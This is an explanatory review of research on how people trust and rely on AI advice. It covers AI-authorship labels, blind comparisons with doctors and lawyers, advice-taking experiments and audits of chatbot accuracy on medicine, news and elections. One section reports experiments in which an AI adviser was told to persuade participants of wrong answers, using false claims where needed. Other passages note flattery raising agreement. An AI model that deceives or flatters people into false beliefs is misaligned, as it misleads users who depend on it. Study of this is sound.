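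Landrum and colleagues suggest that people who are sceptical of medicine, as measured by agreement with statements like "I understand my health better than most doctors do", may look more favourably on AI. In their experiment, more sceptical participants did rate the AI nurse, which was invented for the study, as more competent, but the correlation was weak (0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings). Scepticism was not linked to higher competence ratings for ChatGPT, which people can actually use.

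Doctors can lose trust by using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor who, depending on their group, used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or didn't mention it. The doctor scored 3.88 points for trustworthiness when AI wasn't mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it was. People were also less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI. Trust was lower even when the AI was for administration, although most Americans in Ohio State's poll accepted AI note-taking. People can be comfortable with a doctor using AI for notes and still prefer one who doesn't.

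### Labels on news and political messages

Labels have a similar effect on news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people judged headlines labelled "AI-generated" to be less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers who found this believed that people took the label to mean no human had checked the content.

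Most of these experiments used volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) is stronger evidence because it used a probability sample of British adults. Half read an article labelled as AI-generated, and the other half read the same article without a label. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had little effect on the other outcomes measured.

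The Debrief reports an experiment in which 433 people rated eight social media posts about health, each with or without a notice that AI had generated it. The notice made true posts less credible, as in the headline experiments, but it often made false posts more credible. That is the opposite of what a regulator would want, though with only eight posts, the result may have depended on the particular claims.

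A message can still persuade people who give it a lower rating. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved participants' views by almost 10 points, and that labeling the source as AI or a human expert made no difference. Most participants believed the label they saw. They may have been responding to the arguments, which were the same in either case. With medical advice, however, patients usually can't judge the reasoning themselves and have to rely more on who is giving it.

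### What do people prefer when nobody tells them?

Ayers and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early blind comparison. As Reis and colleagues describe it, doctors who didn't know who had written each reply rated AI replies to medical questions higher for quality and empathy than replies from other doctors. The study is mainly of historical interest here, because ratings by health professionals are little evidence of how patients, who can't check whether the medical content is correct, would judge the same replies.

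In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied this question with lay people. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four doctors then sorted the AI's answers by accuracy. In the main blind comparison, 96 people each rated ten answers drawn from the three groups in the table.

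| Average rating | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory, out of 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer, out of 5 | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People trusted the AI's more accurate answers more than the doctors' answers, and its less accurate answers about as much as the doctors'. The small lead for the less accurate answers could be due to chance, as could the differences in willingness to follow the advice. In a separate test, people could not tell which answers came from a doctor and guessed correctly about half the time.

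The paper's title makes this sound worse than it was. An AI answer could count as less accurate if three of the four doctors marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it as accurate. The doctors' answers were also a weak standard for comparison. They were short replies on a public website, some hasty and full of typing errors, and another six doctors who rated the full set blind found them no more accurate on average than the AI's. A patient talking to their own doctor would get a better answer. It is more worrying that lay readers barely distinguished the AI's good answers from its doubtful ones, rating them only 0.2 points apart on trustworthiness.

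The results are similar for legal advice. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked three British lawyers and ChatGPT for advice on 18 cases about traffic, planning and property. Participants said on a nine-point scale whether they would feel confident acting on the advice. Among 50 people who didn't know who had written each answer, ChatGPT averaged 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74 (*d* = 0.55). In a repeat with 78 new participants, ChatGPT's lead was smaller (*d* = 0.37) but still clear.

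These ratings don't show that ChatGPT gave better advice. In one case, a man had received a ticket under what his family called the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and described an offence under it. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and stated the maximum fine. Someone without legal training could easily find ChatGPT's answer more confident and the lawyer's fussier.

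The AI's advantage probably comes partly from clear writing. Shekar and colleagues found that people understood the AI's answers, accurate or not, better than the doctors'. But in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people trusted unlabelled AI-altered posts only about as much as the human originals. The paper warns that when AI adds new material instead of only polishing the style, it can make a post seem more credible even though nobody has checked the additions.

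There is less evidence about therapy and morals. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing its source. They found the AI's advice comparable to an expert's in scientific quality and empathy, and guessed the author correctly only about as often as chance. Yet they gave higher ratings to advice they *believed* an expert had written. Hiding the source therefore doesn't entirely remove the effect of beliefs about who wrote the advice, because people guess. Clinicians may also look for different things in a reply than a distressed patient would.

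Schneiders and colleagues cite work by Bigman and Gray showing that people dislike machines making moral decisions, mainly because they think a machine can't fully think or feel. People may react differently to moral advice, since they are free to ignore it. Someone who would hate an AI to decide whether their father goes into a care home might still find its advice useful.

### When the text and the label both vary

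Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the two effects together. They took answers to 75 health questions from human professionals and from GPT-4, and gave each answer either a true or a false label about its source. The 142 participants, who didn't know that some labels were false, rated their trust on a five-point scale.

| Real author | Labelled as a human professional | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
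| Human professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Under the same label, GPT-4's answers score slightly higher than the professionals', by 0.06 or 0.11. Labelling an answer as AI-written lowers trust by 0.20 or 0.25, depending on who wrote it. On average, the label therefore has more than twice the effect of the text. When both are labelled correctly, however, the professionals' answers score higher (4.01 against 3.87).

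All four averages are close to 4 out of 5, so even the lowest is favorable. The sample was small and young, with 91% of participants under 35. The preference for GPT-4's text was only just statistically significant, while the effect of the label was clearly significant.

In the legal experiment, a second group of 50 people saw the true author of each piece of advice. ChatGPT's lead was 0.12 points in this group, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.49 in the blind group. The lead shrank because the lawyers' average score was much higher, at 7.30 instead of 6.74, while ChatGPT's was only slightly higher, at 7.42 instead of 7.23. With 50 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that naming the source helped the lawyers more than it hurt ChatGPT.

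### A penalty for AI or a bonus for experts?

Most of the medical experiments can't separate these two explanations, because they compare advice labeled as an AI's with advice labeled as a professional's, without also testing unlabeled advice. Part of what researchers call a bias against AI could be ordinary respect for doctors. If so, the AI label should reduce trust only slightly when the other label carries little prestige. Li and Aral's comparison with a search label fits this, since it found almost no difference in trust.

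Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela's *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 participants in total, also finds an average aversion to AI. The effect was *d* = −0.21, about the size of the penalty in the medical label experiments. The average was −0.27 when AI was compared with a human expert and almost exactly zero when it was compared with a non-expert.

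Respect for experts can't be the whole explanation, though. The British news experiment compared an AI label with no label, and the AI label still lowered perceived accuracy. People may have assumed that a journalist wrote the unlabelled article, but a missing label is a weaker cue than a doctor's name.

Results in the meta-analysis also varied so much that a new experiment on a different product could plausibly find strong aversion to AI or a clear preference for it. People resisted robots much more than software, and the pooled experiments cover things as different as self-driving vehicles and film recommendations, so the average is only a rough guide to chatbots.

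MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a second meta-analysis, of 163 studies, by Lu and colleagues. To explain the variation, they propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. Otherwise, they prefer a person. This explanation fits the British survey in which AI came closest to doctors on detecting skin cancer in photographs and furthest behind on therapy. It also suggests that better medical answers won't remove the penalty if patients still feel that a chatbot treats them like everyone else.

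Another possible cause is the contrast between human and AI text. Jakesch and colleagues found that labelling Airbnb host profiles as AI-written reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. In the meta-analysis, aversion was about twice as strong when the same person judged both a human and an AI. But contrast isn't necessary, because Reis and colleagues found the penalty even when each participant saw the same label on all four pieces of advice.

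### Has the penalty shrunk since 2022?

No published study appears to have run the same label experiment, with the same text and a similar sample, both before ChatGPT's release and in recent years. Without one, nobody can say how much the penalty has changed.

The meta-analysis comes closest to measuring a change over time. Average aversion was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. For judgements of competence, it had fallen to roughly zero. According to *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, resistance has declined especially since 2022. That date is hard to support, because the studies were published no later than 2023, so few of them can have measured reactions to ChatGPT. The later studies also tested different products and tasks from the earlier ones, which could produce a decline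 even if attitudes had not changed.

Experiments published since then still find a penalty. Landrum and colleagues found in 2025 that people rated the human nurse well above the AI nurse for competence (*d* = 0.58), a larger gap than Reis and colleagues found for reliability. This makes it unlikely that the penalty for medical advice had disappeared by mid-2025, but it doesn't show that the penalty has grown, because the two teams used different advice, questions and professionals. Comfort with news made entirely by AI also stayed flat in the Reuters Institute's surveys.

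There is better evidence that AI text itself has become more convincing. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* summarises a meta-analysis of 60 effects from 33,801 participants, in which more recent studies found that people judged AI-written text to be more accurate and credible. This is worrying because the research covers misinformation. If the writing kept improving while labels reduced trust by about the same amount, trust in honestly labelled AI answers would gradually catch up with trust in experts' answers, even among people who still mind that a machine wrote them.

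### Who finds out?

Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that AI is writing the answers. Disclosure matters more when AI text arrives under somebody else's name, as in a message from a clinic or a newspaper article. Shekar and colleagues note that several American hospital systems, including Stanford's, had begun using AI to answer patients' messages.

These organisations have an incentive not to disclose their use of AI, since patients or readers may rate them higher if they keep quiet, at least until somebody finds out. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4's text under a professional's name got the highest average rating of the four combinations, although its lead over the professionals' own text could have been due to chance. A clinic that says it uses AI risks the penalty that Reis and colleagues found even for advice involving a doctor. Outside medicine, *LLM or Human?*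 (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI lost trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that this happened whether or not participants already suspected AI use.

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require labels on some AI content, which removes part of that choice. But readers can't tell from an authorship label whether the content is correct. If labels lower trust in true and false headlines alike, they make people warier without making them better at judging which ones to trust. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reviews research on warnings about disputed content, which shows that when only some items have a warning, people find the rest more credible. AI labels could similarly make human errors and unlabelled AI text more credible.

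Labels probably have less effect in daily life than in these experiments, because many people won't notice them. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who couldn't name the source they had been shown, and Reis and colleagues dropped 137 people from their second experiment for the same reason. Those participants were being paid to read carefully. Few people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed that Google's AI summaries had gone, so most people may not read a small "AI-generated" label.

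## Do people follow chatbot advice more than they say they trust it?

People often follow a chatbot's advice more than they say they trust it, particularly when they can't quickly find out whether the advice was right. In experiments, people have followed an AI that they rated as unreliable, and have abandoned correct answers because of an AI's advice. But people can also praise an AI's advice and then do what they would have done without it.

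### Answer, advice, answer again

To measure reliance, researchers usually ask a person a question, give them advice and let them answer again. When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a new roof will cost £4,000, a chatbot estimates £6,000, and she raises her estimate to £5,500. She has moved £1,500 of the £2,000 between her guess and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

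Her neighbour first guesses £5,400, gets the same advice and also ends on £5,500. He has moved £100 of the £600 between his guess and the chatbot's figure, a weight of about 0.17. Both finish equally close to that figure, but only she relied on it much. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) also makes the point that a final answer alone doesn't show how much someone relied on the advice.

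Because the weight is a ratio, a tiny change in someone's guess can produce a huge weight when their first guess is already close to the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which covers forecasting tasks, therefore leaves out cases where the first guess and the advice were less than five units apart. The average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, so people moved a little less than halfway towards either.

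People can't move partway towards advice on a question with only two possible answers, so researchers count how many switch. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants received advice only when it contradicted their first answer. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. A figure for how often people follow advice therefore looks higher if it includes cases in which they already agreed.

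Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly have to rely on people's own reports of whether they followed a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites Luettgau and colleagues, who found that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

### From algorithm aversion to conversation

Two well-known findings from before ChatGPT seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people abandoned algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and called this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred algorithmic advice to human judgement, and called this algorithm appreciation.

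Later reviews suggest that people prefer AI for some tasks and humans for others. In the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the preference for AI on tasks that seemed to suit it (*d* = 0.27) was weaker than the preference for humans on other tasks (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, for example, but are reluctant to rely on it for film recommendations.

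The same meta-analysis offers some evidence against the idea that people rely on AI more than they admit. The preference for AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, so if anything people favoured AI more in what they said than in what they did. However, the studies listed in its supplement date from 2022 or earlier, and many concern robots, hiring software or numerical forecasts.

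*Not all AI is created equal*, the other large meta-analysis, found that effects were smaller in more realistic experiments. Some of the aversion found in older studies may therefore have come from their artificial experiments.

A chatbot's advice also differs from a bare number, such as a forecast of 340 sales, because a chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and compliment the person who raises them. This could make bad advice more persuasive, but it also gives the person more chances to notice mistakes.

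### Four experiments with an adviser that might be wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues tested how much people rely on AI assistants in conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball or an exact scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. Participants got about half right.

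They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. To give the adviser a track record, the researchers told it to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

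The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. A "hint" was a single message stating an answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply.

| Experiment and adviser | Participants receiving advice | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
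| 2: AI conversation | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | 106 students | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | 97 students | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 3: AI hint | 103 students | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3: AI hint | 114 students | No | 19% | | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4: Human conversation | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

The rates are higher in the first two experiments partly because each participant's fifth question was one they felt very unsure about. In the third, Jones and colleagues made persuasion much harder by choosing the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%.

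Feedback on the AI's accuracy made a large difference in the third experiment. Among participants who received it, 67% followed an AI that had been right four times, and 21% followed one that had been wrong four times. Among those who weren't told the AI's track record, 38% followed the always-right AI and 48% followed the always-wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance.

In that experiment the AI's fifth answer was always wrong, so the 67% who followed it after getting reliable advice earlier gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Learning to trust the AI had made them easier to mislead.

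In the second experiment, which had no feedback, participants judged that the always-wrong AI made mistakes more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. They did so although the instructions had warned them that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any track record. People then relied on it less after seeing it make mistakes. Their initial receptiveness fits Logg's findings, and their later wariness fits Dietvorst's.

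These experiments show that people can rely heavily on bad advice, but not how often they do so in daily life, because the conditions were unusual. The first three used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth used adults recruited online. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and questions such as how smooth billiard balls are would matter little to most people. The researchers measured answers immediately, so the effects may have faded by the next day. They also told the AI to persuade people, using false claims if necessary, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are usually accidental and mixed in with many correct answers.

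### Do people follow an AI more than a person?

Across all five conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's first answer. In the fifth conversation, when the adviser always disagreed, the gap was wider, about 71% to 48%.

The human advisers were other participants, not experts. They had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, which in about half of the conversations was the opposite of what they had first thought. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they sometimes supported a correct answer with an invented fact, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall." So the experiment shows that an AI is more persuasive than a stranger who may know nothing about physics, but not how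 it would compare with a physicist. The forecasting study, which used advice from a human expert, found almost no difference.

Jones and colleagues had called the AI only "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to it correctly guessed that it was an AI. Mistaking it for a person therefore doesn't explain why participants followed its advice.

The clearest counterexample is *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers entered participants in a lottery with a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told participants truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

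People rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92) and found its advice more convincing. A random person advised by ChatGPT would give a higher trust rating than a random person advised by a human about 74% of the time. Yet people who talked to ChatGPT donated an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who talked to nobody. Chance could explain all of the differences in donations.

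Participants may still have taken ChatGPT's advice into account. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, so following either would have led to similar donations. ChatGPT also affirmed what people already planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans, which could have made it popular without changing what they gave. The subject probably mattered too, because most people have their own idea of what to do with £97, while someone who knows no physics has good reason to defer on a physics question.

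Maier and colleagues cite other studies with similarly mixed results. In one experiment, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a human. In another, which used economic games, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it.

### Can people tell when a chatbot is wrong?

Relying heavily on chatbots would do little harm if people could spot the wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether 301 Americans could do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each participant saw an AI's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

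Participants who saw the AI's ordinary explanations were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

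In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did respond sensibly to the words "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to believe.

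On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the AI's. The researchers had deliberately included many questions that the models found hard, and the AI was right only about half the time. But participants had little else to rely on. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI's answers to the same questions.

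The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long out of date. Current chatbots make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but people may be no better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

Jones and colleagues found that people resisted false claims better when they already felt sure of a correct answer. Among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, the AI was about 17 points more successful when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a false claim. Among those who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. This protection is limited because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, as 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

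Experiments with more realistic tools had similar results. Yazan and colleagues describe one in which people with access to an AI checked facts less and did worse when answering medical questions. In another, people who mainly used chatbots felt confident even when their accuracy was low, and some explained that the answers "sounded reasonable".

Adding signals of reliability to a chatbot's answers seems to change people's trust only slightly. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various confidence ratings and source notices. The effects on trust were small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Confidence ratings can also discourage people from checking answers themselves. One interviewee took "very confident" to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked,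 "So I wouldn't need to do that".

### Does reliance grow over time?

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while many people have used chatbots for years. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone.

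The researchers had removed the items the AI got wrong, so its advice was good. Participants changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer, and kept it in 99% of those they began with a right one. Their accuracy was about 21 points higher with the AI's help.

Rani and colleagues also counted phrases of agreement with the AI, such as "you're right" and "that makes sense", and found that agreement rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. Over the same period, people's accuracy fell by 15.3 points on new items they judged alone straight after using the AI. Almost all of the drop came from failing to recognise fake items.

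The researchers interpret the results as growing dependence on AI. They may be right, but no comparison group did the task without AI, so fatigue, boredom or harder items could have contributed. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had used the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Phrases of agreement are also only an indirect sign of reliance, especially when the AI is right.

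The evidence from personal questions is weaker. In a three-week study, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people with a flattering AI increasingly used it to interpret their lives and relationships. People with a more balanced AI showed no clear increase, but the difference between the two trends wasn't statistically significant. Nobody has yet shown that reliance grows steadily with use, and Jones's results suggest it may start too high to grow much.

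### Why follow advice you don't trust?

People can follow a chatbot's advice more than they say they trust it, partly because reliance depends on what else they have to go on as well as how they rate the source. If a woman thinks a chatbot is right about car repairs 60% of the time, and that her own guess between two possible faults is right 50% of the time, she gets the best results by following the chatbot every time. An experiment would then show her relying on it completely, even though she would tell a pollster that she trusts it only moderately.

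This explains the people in Steyvers's experiment well, but it can't explain everyone in Jones's. Participants who had watched an AI get all four questions wrong should have chosen the opposite of whatever it said. Instead, 61% accepted its answer in the first experiment, although the group rated it as unreliable in a survey afterwards. They were so unsure of the right answer that about 40% might have switched by chance, so the AI's real influence was smaller than 61% suggests, but it should have been zero or negative.

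Convenience is another possible reason. Speed is the main reason people give for asking chatbots about health and news, and accepting an answer takes less effort than checking it. But accepting a bare hint takes even less effort than having a conversation first, and in Jones's third experiment only 17% followed hints, compared with 42% who followed the AI after a conversation. Convenience better explains why people consult a chatbot and don't check the answer afterwards. Jones's participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so the experiments can't show how many would have checked. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, most American AI users said they checked answers at least some of the time.

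The difference between hints and conversations fits the idea that argument persuades people, as does the finding that longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them more discerning. In the legal experiments by Schneiders and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice was harder to read than the lawyers' (72 against 57 on an index where higher scores mean harder text), and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Flattery may also persuade people. In Jones's conversations, people were more likely to give in when the AI had flattered them in its first message, although this is only a correlation. The donation experiment shows the limit of persuasion as an explanation, since people found ChatGPT much more convincing than a human but gave no more or less.

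A third possibility is that people distrust AI in general but not the specific answers it gives them. This fits the surveys in which users rate the answers they received more highly than chatbots in general, and the experiments in which people prefer AI text until it is labeled as AI. It also fits the participants who knew their adviser was an AI and followed its advice anyway. It fits less well with the first experiment, in which people followed the assistant that was always wrong and then rated that same assistant as unreliable.

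General wariness of chatbots may have little effect on how people use them. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged overconfident, flattering or possibly invented answers during their normal conversations. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used chatbots. A study this small could easily miss a modest change. Still, the participants were warned only that an answer might be wrong, unlike in Jones's experiments, where feedback that an answer was wrong reduced reliance.

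## Are the answers good enough to deserve the trust?

AI answers are good enough to trust for some uses, and for a few the public may trust them too little. AI now does better than generalist doctors on difficult diagnoses when it can query a complete medical record. The evidence that it helps people who type in their own symptoms is much weaker. Answers about news and voting still contain enough mistakes that the details are worth checking.

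Rising trust is a mistake only if it exceeds the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose a chatbot was right about drug interactions 60% of the time three years ago and is right 90% of the time now, while its users expected 50% then and expect 70% now. Their trust has risen by 20 points, but they now underrate the chatbot by 20 points instead of 10.

Too little trust can also be harmful, since ignoring correct advice to go to hospital can do as much damage as following wrong advice to stay at home. It therefore makes more sense to compare a chatbot with the help a person would otherwise get than with perfection. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters won't spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have advised them to use an internet search instead of AI, but he said the tools were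 becoming more accurate.

### 83% for the AI, 36% for the doctors

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. In the study, published in *Science* that October, the system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

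The hard cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the method, explains how the researchers turned them into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and decides what to ask and which tests to order. A second AI model, the "gatekeeper", has the rest of the case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Visits and tests have a price, so a doctor who orders every scan may find the answer but will score badly on cost. This is more demanding than a multiple-choice exam, in which the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts.

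MAI-DxO is a system of several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors and debate the possible diagnoses, not a chatbot that people can consult at home. But according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system's gains came largely from better underlying models, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An ordinary chatbot built on models like these probably has much of the same ability.

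The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. In practice, specialists or whole teams would handle cases this difficult, but according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), the study's doctors weren't specialists working together. Help made a difference to them, as they got only 22% right without reference materials, according to the Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Consulting a colleague might have raised their score further. The AI's 33-point lead in the emergency cases is harder to explain away, because those cases were more ordinary.

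The study also measured diagnoses, not whether anyone got better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Evidence on patient outcomes may come from hospitals. Microsoft has begun research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026) reports that Google is testing its own medical AI, AMIE, in real visits.

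### What changes when the patient is at home

Real patients may give a chatbot less information than the simulated cases did. A man with chest pain at home may not mention that it started when he climbed the stairs, he may describe breathlessness as feeling tired, and he can't order a blood test. The mix of cases is different too. Every simulated case had a known diagnosis, and the hardest were published in a journal because they were unusual, whereas most people who ask about a headache have nothing seriously wrong. A chatbot for the public has to spot the rare emergency without sending everyone else to hospital, and a high score on the simulated cases is little evidence that it can.

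In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. They asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, whether that was self-care, calling an ambulance or something in between. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home.

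| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than those who used their normal sources. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and others failed to pick the right condition from the several the chatbot suggested. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in similar words and got opposite advice. Communication was only part of the problem, since the table shows that the models alone chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time.

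All three models are long out of date. Current ones have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking for missing details, which was essential to the task in Microsoft's simulation. Only a repeat of the trial with current chatbots could show how much of the gap remains. Until then, neither 83% nor 34.5% is a good estimate of how often someone using today's ChatGPT at home will reach the right diagnosis.

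### How many news answers are wrong?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest international audits of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

The EBU-BBC report found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* takes its title from that figure, but "issue" is broader than "error". An answer that gave the right facts but attributed them to the wrong article could still count towards the 45%. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information.

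Figures from other audits range from about 5% to 90%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI products before the American midterm elections.

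| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Inaccuracy, bias or poor choice of sources, on elections | 90% |
| EBU, October 2025 | Any significant issue, on news | 45% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error, on elections | Nearly 36% |
| EBU, October 2025 | Major accuracy error, on news | 20% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate fact, on how to vote | 13.9% |
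| Gardner, October 2026 | Could mislead a voter, on how to vote | 5.9% |

Much of the spread probably comes from what the auditors counted. "At least one factual error" is a strict test for a long answer, because one wrong date among twenty correct statements is enough to fail it. The highest figures can also be the least typical. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates "as high as 48 percent", which is the worst result, not the average.

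The best evidence of improvement is in the EBU report, which compares the BBC's results with those from the BBC's earlier study. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU said in October 2025 it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have followed, so the report's figures describe chatbots that are more than a year old.

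Chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Caulfield, an expert NPR consulted, said that a teacher whose students did that well with a traditional search engine "would be ecstatic".

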